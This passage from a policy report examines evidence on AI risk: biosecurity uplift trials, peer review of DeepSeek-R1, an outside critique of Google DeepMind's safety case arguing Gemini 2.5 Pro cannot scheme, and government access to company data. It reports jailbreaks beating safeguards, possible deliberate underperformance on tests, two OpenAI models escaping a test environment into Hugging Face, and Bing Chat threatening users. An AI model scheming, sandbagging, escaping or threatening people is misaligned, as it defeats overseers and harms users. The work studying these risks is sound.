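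A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compared this result with the laboratory trial and suggested that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical work. People often attribute such a gap to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. In October 2026 Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warned against relying on tacit knowledge as a defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. They drew on their team's years of laboratory experience, which is useful evidence, though it isn't measured data.

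A reanalysis of the Active Site trial gives firmer support for part of their argument. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials. Many of them also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt.

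Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of the 56 participants but 41% of the 29 who reached the hands-on stage, so many of the failures came before that stage. Those 29 may also have been more able than the rest, which would make the physical work look easier than it was. The chat transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates what novices could do with AI now.

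Companies' conclusions became firmer during 2026. Anthropic included two more uplift trials in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. By June, it was treating its Mythos 5 model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

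Late evidence is a bigger problem for models with downloadable weights, such as the one that Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduced in November. If a later trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's trial and the laboratory trial comes from differences in scoring. Anthropic gave partial credit for an incomplete plan, while the laboratory trial's main outcome counted only complete success. The results look more alike when the two trials are compared on both measures.

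| Measure | Anthropic's written plans, Claude Opus 4 | Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Complete success | Nobody, with or without AI, avoided critical failures | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Partial progress | Average score of 63% with AI, 25% without | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps |

In both studies, novices with AI got further than those without it, but the researchers found no sign that more of them completed the whole task. The size of the partial gain differed between the studies, probably for several reasons. A chatbot can supply much of a written plan, but in a laboratory someone still has to do the work and notice when it is going wrong. Anthropic's participants also worked for two days at most, which gave those with only the internet little time to catch up, while both groups in the laboratory study had eight weeks.

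The models were not the main reason for the different results, if they were a reason at all, because Claude Opus 4 was among those available in the laboratory. Safeguards are also an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic removed them for its trial and the laboratory participants used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers. Neither study measured how much help an ordinary customer would get from the protected product.

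Chance may explain some of the remaining difference. Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 is just within the range that the laboratory researchers considered plausible for a typical task. The two results agree only weakly, however, because one ratio compares average grades and the other compares success rates.

### "Not ruled out" and "shown"

Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it has the dangerous ability. If a model fails an easy but necessary task in a rule-out test, the company can stop testing. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

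By 2025 the best models were passing many of the easy tests, so companies could no longer use those tests to show that the models were safe. Passing them did not prove that the models were dangerous either. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards while this was uncertain, and both described their decisions accurately. A newspaper or minister who cites those decisions as proof that AI can help a novice make a biological weapon claims more than the companies did.

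The difference found in the laboratory trial was not statistically significant, but it may still be real, and the trial would probably have missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They tested novices on separate, simplified tasks, with models that several companies have since replaced, and the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

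Omitting necessary safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas unnecessary safeguards cost the company money and annoy legitimate biologists by sometimes blocking their questions. It was therefore reasonable for the companies to act on evidence too weak for a scientific assessment to report as a finding.

### Reporting hazardous tests

The security case for secrecy is unusually strong for biological weapons tests. Anthropic could not responsibly publish a detailed rubric for grading a weapons plan or a full record of where a model failed. The rubric would list what a good plan contains, and an attacker could use the record to learn which of the model's answers to distrust.

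The laboratory researchers reduced this problem by designing tasks around harmless substitutes. This let them publish their success criteria, participant numbers and statistical methods, after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had assessed the risks. The substitutes also made the test further from the real danger. Anthropic's participants planned for an actual weapon, but outsiders cannot examine the plans.

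McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard to help developers report more about their chemical and biological tests without revealing hazardous content. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and it includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template. It is meant to let outsiders judge whether a developer has disclosed enough to show that a test was rigorous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three company reports published before it.

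The first version of STREAM covers question sets and similar tests of the model alone. Human trials need a similar standard, which could be based on CONSORT, the medical checklist for reporting randomised trials that Hong and colleagues followed. Most of the information such a checklist requires is safe to publish. Anthropic could have reported the exact number of people in each group, how it assigned them, how many dropped out, whether the graders were blind and what its margins of error meant, without describing any step in making a weapon. Outside partners with access to the full assessment could then have checked whether the withheld results contradicted the published ones.

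### How the two international reports put it

The International AI Safety Report gave the companies' own reason for adding the new safeguards, which was that tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. The companies made this decision under uncertainty, and the report did not present it as a finding about what novices can do.

The laboratory trial appeared on 18 February, too late for the 2026 edition. Because of the delay in publishing this independent research, the writers had the companies' results but not the most useful evidence to weigh against them.

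The United Nations panel reported in July 2026, after the trial became public, and listed biological misuse among its gaps. That caution was fair, but officials need to know whether a gap means nobody has studied the question or the studies are inconclusive. The panel could have written that novices using mid-2025 models got somewhat further in a laboratory, that the trial was too small to show whether more of them would finish, and that developers considered their newer models more dangerous.

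## Outside review of company papers: DeepSeek-R1 and a Google DeepMind safety case

Anthropic and OpenAI published their biological tests in system cards, which companies don't normally submit to journals. Outside specialists have examined two other company papers more closely. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put a paper about its R1 model through peer review at *Nature*. In 2026 a small team published a long critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning pursuing hidden aims against its developer. Both reviews were useful, but they appeared long after people had started using the models.

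### DeepSeek-R1 at *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with a preprint and freely downloadable weights. It submitted the paper to *Nature* on 14 February, and eight specialists reviewed it over several rounds, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). *Nature* published the paper on 17 September. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By the time the paper was published, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

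To make R1, DeepSeek trained an existing model, V3 Base, by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the reviewers, explained the method in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model makes, say, 15 attempts at a problem and receives a reward for the correct ones. If all 15 are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the starting model is already right some of the time, and outsiders wanted to know how V3 Base had become so good. In January, media reports had said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

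In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek described R1 in less human terms and gave more technical detail, including the kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that, in the published results, R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests. But DeepSeek also tested R1 on 1,120 of its own safety questions and found it "relatively unsafe" without the company's external safeguards. Jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, made every model in the comparison significantly less safe.

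The result without safeguards mattered most to people running their own copies of R1, because the weights do not include DeepSeek's external safeguards. DeepSeek's advice that these users add comparable protection was good, but many of them had been running the model for months by the time the advice appeared in *Nature*.

The paper also described a model that was no longer DeepSeek's latest. In August, DeepSeek had announced V3.1 and said that its reasoning mode reached answers faster than R1-0528, the May update of R1.

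### What the *Nature* reviewers could not verify

DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data. In correspondence published alongside the paper, it told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3 Base had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text written by AI.

Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who also reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek's denial was true. He found it plausible because other laboratories had tried the same training method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without copied examples. Their work is good evidence that DeepSeek could have built R1 that way, but showing that it did would require the training data or records of how the company collected it.

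An AI governance researcher complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text covered the origin of the training data in a single sentence. The 83 pages of supplementary material gave the number of mathematics problems and the amount of code, but did not explain where they came from, how DeepSeek had collected them or whether copyright was an issue. The researcher also objected that DeepSeek had used only static safety tests, which cannot show how a model will cope with malicious users. This is a little harsh, since DeepSeek did test jailbreaks, but attackers keep inventing new ones, so results from a fixed set will tend to make a model look safer than it is.

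The cost of training attracted more attention than the safety results. DeepSeek said training R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips, the first cost estimate it had released for the model, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The figure covers only turning V3 Base into R1. DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on V3 Base itself, so $294,000 is roughly 5% of the total by the company's own figures. Outside estimates for the base model range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Journal reviewers do not normally audit a company's computing bills, so the published figure still depends on DeepSeek's own reporting.

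Kambhampati thought the process worthwhile, and said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by letting other scientists verify and improve its methods. He still disagreed with part of the paper after it came out, although the reviewers had persuaded DeepSeek to tone down its language. DeepSeek had pointed to the growing use of words such as "wait" in R1's written reasoning during training as a sign that the model had learned to reflect on its work. Kambhampati doubts that the written steps correspond to how the model reaches an answer, because the training rewarded everything the model wrote on the way to a correct answer, including the dead ends. He also warned that a high score on a fixed set of problems may come from memory.

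### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power maintain one throughout a system's life. The format suits outside review because the developer has to explain how its test results support its conclusion, so critics can identify the step that fails. A system card can report test scores without explaining how they led the company to release the model.

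Google DeepMind published its argument about scheming in May 2025. It had two main steps:

1. A model that wanted to cause severe harm would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, which means some understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, judging by its performance on test tasks.

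The conclusion follows if both steps are right, but the tests support only the second. If a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, a poor score on the stealth tests would not be reassuring, and the safety case would depend entirely on the tests of situational awareness.

### How the outside team worked

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published their review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, as a preprint on 27 April. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. Between them they knew about system safety, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case.

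The review team had almost no inside access. They read DeepMind's paper, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Before the project began, DeepMind clarified its main claim, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft. DeepMind had also released the tests, but the team concentrated on the argument and did not report rerunning them.

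Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too soon. They then checked the logic step by step, worked out for themselves how an AI system used inside Google might cause serious harm, and looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's claims. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. A developer writing its own safety case has an incentive to look for supporting evidence, so someone needs to look for evidence against it.

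Two of the reviewers also asked how strongly each test result supported the claim it was meant to support. The measure behind this is the likelihood ratio:

P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

If a model without an ability always fails a test, and a model with the ability would fail only one time in 20, a failure makes the odds that the ability is missing 20 times higher. If a capable model would fail half the time, because the test poorly matches real conditions, a failure only doubles those odds. The reviewers thought exact numbers for Gemini would be too subjective, so they used verbal grades. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They gave the matching claims about situational awareness the same grades.

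### The gaps they found

Several of the problems came from missing definitions. The table lists the main ones.

| What a reviewer needs to know | What DeepMind had published |
|---|---|
| Which decision the case supports | Unclear. The model card cites the case, but DeepMind may have meant it only as research. |
| What counts as severe harm | No threshold. The reviewers chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. |
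| What the system includes | Test results for the model, but no account of the tools, memory and safeguards it would have in use. |
| Who will use it | Staff inside the company, which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. |
| How long the conclusion holds | For immediate successors within four months, with no measurable conditions for ending it sooner. |

The most damaging criticism was of the first step in DeepMind's argument, which held that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so an AI under similar oversight could not either. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found that it was a short paragraph of analogy. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million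 Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it is a weak example. The CrowdStrike loss was well above that threshold. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind was mainly worried about deliberate harm, but DeepMind worded its premise so broadly that one large accident could contradict it.

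DeepMind had also not ruled out that Gemini was deliberately underperforming on the tests, which would make a capable model look as harmless as one that lacked the ability. The reviewers doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever justify a high-stakes decision. In aviation and nuclear power, assessors also examine how an organisation controls changes, whether its staff are competent and who has the authority to stop a release. Only DeepMind could supply that information about Gemini.

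Some of the other complaints matter less. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases, and a notation called Claims Argument Evidence. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop the method and co-wrote guidance for the notation. DeepMind's departures from the notation's rules may matter to a specialist without making Gemini any more dangerous.

The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one. A research paper can leave open which Google employees would have access, but the company would have to settle that before giving anyone access. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps were typical of the field and praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do. They also worried that their criticism might discourage companies from publishing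 safety cases. That risk is real, because a company that released only test scores would have given them much less to criticise.

Their recommendations would make the next review easier. A company should state which decision a safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, where the argument is weakest and what would make the case expire. If some evidence has to stay secret, the company should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Ideally, those reviewers could also run their own tests and inspect the logs. The team wanted the company, rather than named employees, to sign the case as its author, because the company is responsible for deploying the model.

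### Timing, access and the power to force changes

The review of DeepMind's safety case came even later than the one at *Nature*. It appeared almost a year after the safety case, and DeepMind had extended its conclusion only to models that followed within four months. Counting from the paper's publication, that period had ended about seven months earlier. The recommendations could still help with later safety cases, but they came too late to affect how anyone used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first year.

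The *Nature* reviewers had better access to the model because anyone could download and test R1, and they could question DeepSeek for months. Neither group could inspect the internal records of the company whose paper it reviewed. This limited the team reviewing DeepMind's safety case more, because the case depended on how Google supervised Gemini's use, which outsiders could not learn by testing the model.

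The journal also had leverage over DeepSeek, because its editors could refuse to publish until the company answered the reviewers, and DeepSeek did revise its paper. The editors could have insisted on the training data too, but evidently did not. They had no power over the model itself, which was already on thousands of computers. Barrett and colleagues could not require DeepMind to do anything, but they could publish every objection they had, whereas a journal's editor decides which of a reviewer's complaints the author must answer.

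### Peer review for system cards

In an accompanying editorial, *Nature* argued for peer review of AI models, the South China Morning Post reported. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, agreed that other companies should follow DeepSeek in submitting their models to peer review. System cards would be a natural first document for them to submit.

Peer review would probably fix many ordinary reporting faults. For example, a competent reviewer would have asked Anthropic for the group sizes missing from its report of its biological weapons trial, and the company could have supplied them in an afternoon.

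Journal review is too slow to finish before a model's release, because a developer with competitors will not hold the model back for seven months while *Nature* reviews its system card. But a useful review can be faster. Barrett and colleagues noticed many of the problems with DeepMind's safety case on their first reading, and those with the most relevant experience noticed the most. A few experienced people could find undefined terms and missing numbers in a draft system card within a week or two, although they would have little time to repeat any tests.

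Companies could also submit their test methods for review before the next model is ready, since they reuse many tests from one model to the next. Some journals already review study plans before researchers collect data. For AI tests, this would move the slowest part of the review out of the hurried weeks before a release.

Peer review can also make a company's claims sound better established than they are. Security Boulevard wrote that DeepSeek's paper "refuted" the accusation that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI, but the company had only denied it, and one of the paper's reviewers remained unsure. A reviewed system card should therefore include a short statement of which claims the reviewers checked and which they took on trust.

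The objection that the company selects the data is harder to answer. The *Nature* reviewers could tell that R1's training data was missing because every language model has some. They would have had no such clue if DeepSeek had run an extra safety test and left out a bad result. Reviewing the test plan in advance would help, since the reviewers could compare the finished card with the plan and ask about any missing test. But a company could still run tests that it left out of the plan. To find those, outsiders need to gather evidence inside the company themselves, or a government has to require the company to hand it over.

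## Governments that receive confidential company data

Public bodies in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States already receive unpublished information about companies' AI models. The UK relies on companies to cooperate. The EU and California can require them to hand over certain documents, and New York will be able to from January 2027. Officials see much more of this material than outside scientists do.

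### Voluntary access in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, has tested AI models for the government since November 2023. Companies let it use their models through an API, which allows it to send requests to a model and receive answers without having a copy of the model. It can use some models before release, and the safeguards sometimes differ from those on the public version. The institute often cannot train a model further for its tests, which is one reason it thinks it may underestimate what models can do.

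Because the institute runs its own tests, a company cannot hide a bad result from it by leaving it out of a report. But a company can withhold the whole model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand one, and cites a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. In the same week, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

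The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report in the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is long enough for the institute to miss its chance to test a model before release.

The UK government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has not yet done so. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

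*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's approach. The committee also notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

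A British law would help, but as the committee acknowledged, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The UK could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company that objected could release the model elsewhere first.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with government colleagues and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Before the 2024 general election, a parliamentary committee had asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release and to summarise the results, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included a summary but did not name the models.

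The report covers more than 30 systems. Most of its charts plot individual models by release date, with a line for the best result so far. No chart identifies a model or its developer. The institute also withholds the details of its most dangerous tests.

One of the main findings is that the best models completed just over 10% of the cyberattack tasks that the institute rated as apprentice level in early 2024, and 50% on average by late 2025. Even a reader without access to the tests can see that the report defines "apprentice" inconsistently. The opening summary defines it as someone with less than a year of experience, while the glossary gives one to three years. The definition does not affect the trend, but it might affect how capable a minister thinks the models are.

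The institute also reports that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for recovering a virus when they used AI rather than only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so comparing them can exaggerate a difference. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% succeeded with AI. If 50% had succeeded, the figure with AI would be 82%, only 1.6 times the internet group's rate. The institute does not give the success rates or the number of participants alongside the result, although publishing them would not help anyone make a virus.

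The institute adds that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The heavier users may also have been more determined. The institute gives no figures. A laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published two months later found no increase in the share of novices who completed the main task. Nobody outside the institute can tell whether the two results conflict.

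Outsiders can check some of the report against other evidence. The institute used METR's method to estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles about every eight months, so researchers can compare the figure with METR's public data. It has also published papers on its political persuasion experiments and its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself. Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, is open source, and other countries' institutes use it. But outsiders cannot rerun the tests that use private biology and chemistry questions, and without the models' names they cannot try to reproduce a particular score.

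Anonymity also protects companies from embarrassment. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards on biological misuse in one unnamed model, and more than seven hours to break those in another released six months later. In the same passage, the institute credits OpenAI and Anthropic by name with methods that had improved safeguards, but it does not name the company whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes, which a business choosing between products would want to know.

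Anyone who follows the industry could guess some of the unnamed models from the release dates on the charts. The institute has also named models elsewhere. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The institute is the closest of the public bodies discussed here to the trusted intermediary that Pouget and colleagues proposed. It uses its private access to produce results that a scientific assessment can cite, and it published its trends report about two months after the release of the newest models covered. It also shares findings with companies, national security agencies and other governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). But an intermediary would also collect information that companies already hold, such as incident records and usage data, and the trends report contains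 very little of that.

### What the EU requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It adds duties for the most capable ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

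Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content, following a template from the AI Office. It must also keep technical documentation about how it built and tested the model, and give it to the Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the documentation or the incident reports.

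The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the Act. A developer may sign the code or show compliance in some other way. Developers that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to send the AI Office two main documents. The first is an unredacted framework that explains how the company will assess and limit severe risks. The second is a report on each model, normally due by the time the model goes on sale, that gives the test results and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

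Signatories also agree to report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that their model was involved. The limit ranges from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under the code, a company publishes a summary of its framework and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company is the first to judge whether it is. It may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. An outside scientist may therefore find only a few pages about a model on which the AI Office has a full report.

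### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not have ties to AI developers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if it justifies the request and needs the information for its work. The Commission decides whether to send the request.

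This gives the panel a legal route to private company data, which the United Nations panel lacks. The Commission may also appoint panel members to help evaluate a model. Members must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they see, so they could warn the AI Office about a company's test results but could not simply publish the data in a journal.

### Enforcement since August 2026

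The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to fix problems, and have a model withdrawn from the market. For an evaluation, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; the Act itself). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

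The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative before enforcement began.

An incident in July had shown why the Office might want to ask questions instead of waiting for reports. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by Gao (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Uuk reports that by November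 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

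The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body in this comparison, but it does not yet act as an intermediary. The Act does not require it to publish a combined account of the model reports it receives. It could do so without exposing a company's methods, for example by stating how many developers had been unable to rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. The Office's power to fine companies may also make them less frank. A developer will have its lawyers read anything it sends to a regulator, whereas its engineers might tell a purely scientific body more.

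### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

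| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Much the same |
| Confidential filings | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally | Much the same, plus statements about who owns the company |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
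| Who receives the filings | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons | On similar grounds |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The filings about internal use are particularly valuable because a developer does not have to produce a system card for a model that only its staff use. But the public does not see these filings, and California exempts them from its public records law.

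California has a good rule on redactions. A company that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. Readers can then tell a trade secret from a security risk. The company must also keep the full version for five years. But the rule applies only to text that the company wrote and then removed, so a company that leaves a bad result out of a short summary from the start does not have to disclose the omission.

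The company is also the first to decide what counts as a trade secret. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a stronger check by letting the state's attorney general read a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. California has no equivalent right, although its attorney general could seek the full document while enforcing the law.

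From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with combined and anonymised information about serious incidents. This is the closest American law comes to the intermediary that Pouget and colleagues had in mind. The report will cover only incidents, so assessors won't learn from it how unreleased models performed in tests. Anonymising the information will also be difficult because so few companies are covered. The office mainly handles emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it will need AI specialists to judge whether a company has described an incident properly. New York's office must also report annually, but its staff will work on AI companies full time.

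### Access for the federal government

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in these agreements in May 2026, and the center had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

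President Trump later signed an executive order giving the government a "voluntary" preview of certain models before any other outside partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models should have been previewed, let alone what officials found. In October, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported.

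The federal government is the weakest of these bodies as an intermediary for science, although it probably has the best access. Its reviews serve national security, so its reviewers have good reasons to keep their findings secret, and a scientific assessment cannot cite secret findings.

Congress is considering three major bills that would widen this access, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on access because it would place government evaluators inside companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give officials the kind of leverage drug regulators have over manufacturers.

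### How much evidence should regulation need?

Supporters and opponents of these laws disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with stricter duties, and said that AI rules should be based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

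Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence favours whoever controls the evidence. If regulators wait for published proof of harm, a company can delay regulation by publishing less. Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

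Companies may also avoid creating the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses not to write down dangers, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. An engineer who follows this advice will mention a fault only in conversation, leaving assessors no record of it.

Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence.

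They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. One would give the authorities each company's full documents and the public a redacted version, roughly as the EU's code does now. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five. The UK met only one, because it has its institute.

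The distinction is persuasive and answers much of the objection to SB 1047, but it is less clear in practice because a process rule can have substantive effects. A requirement to finish an outside assessment before release is a process rule, but it prevents a company from releasing a model during the assessment.

Newsom had asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice after the veto. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that outside evaluators get legal protection for good-faith research, and that developers report harmful incidents to the government. It cited tobacco and oil companies, whose own research had identified dangers long before the public knew of them. It also argued that outside testers are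 more numerous and varied than a company's staff, and have less at stake in the result.
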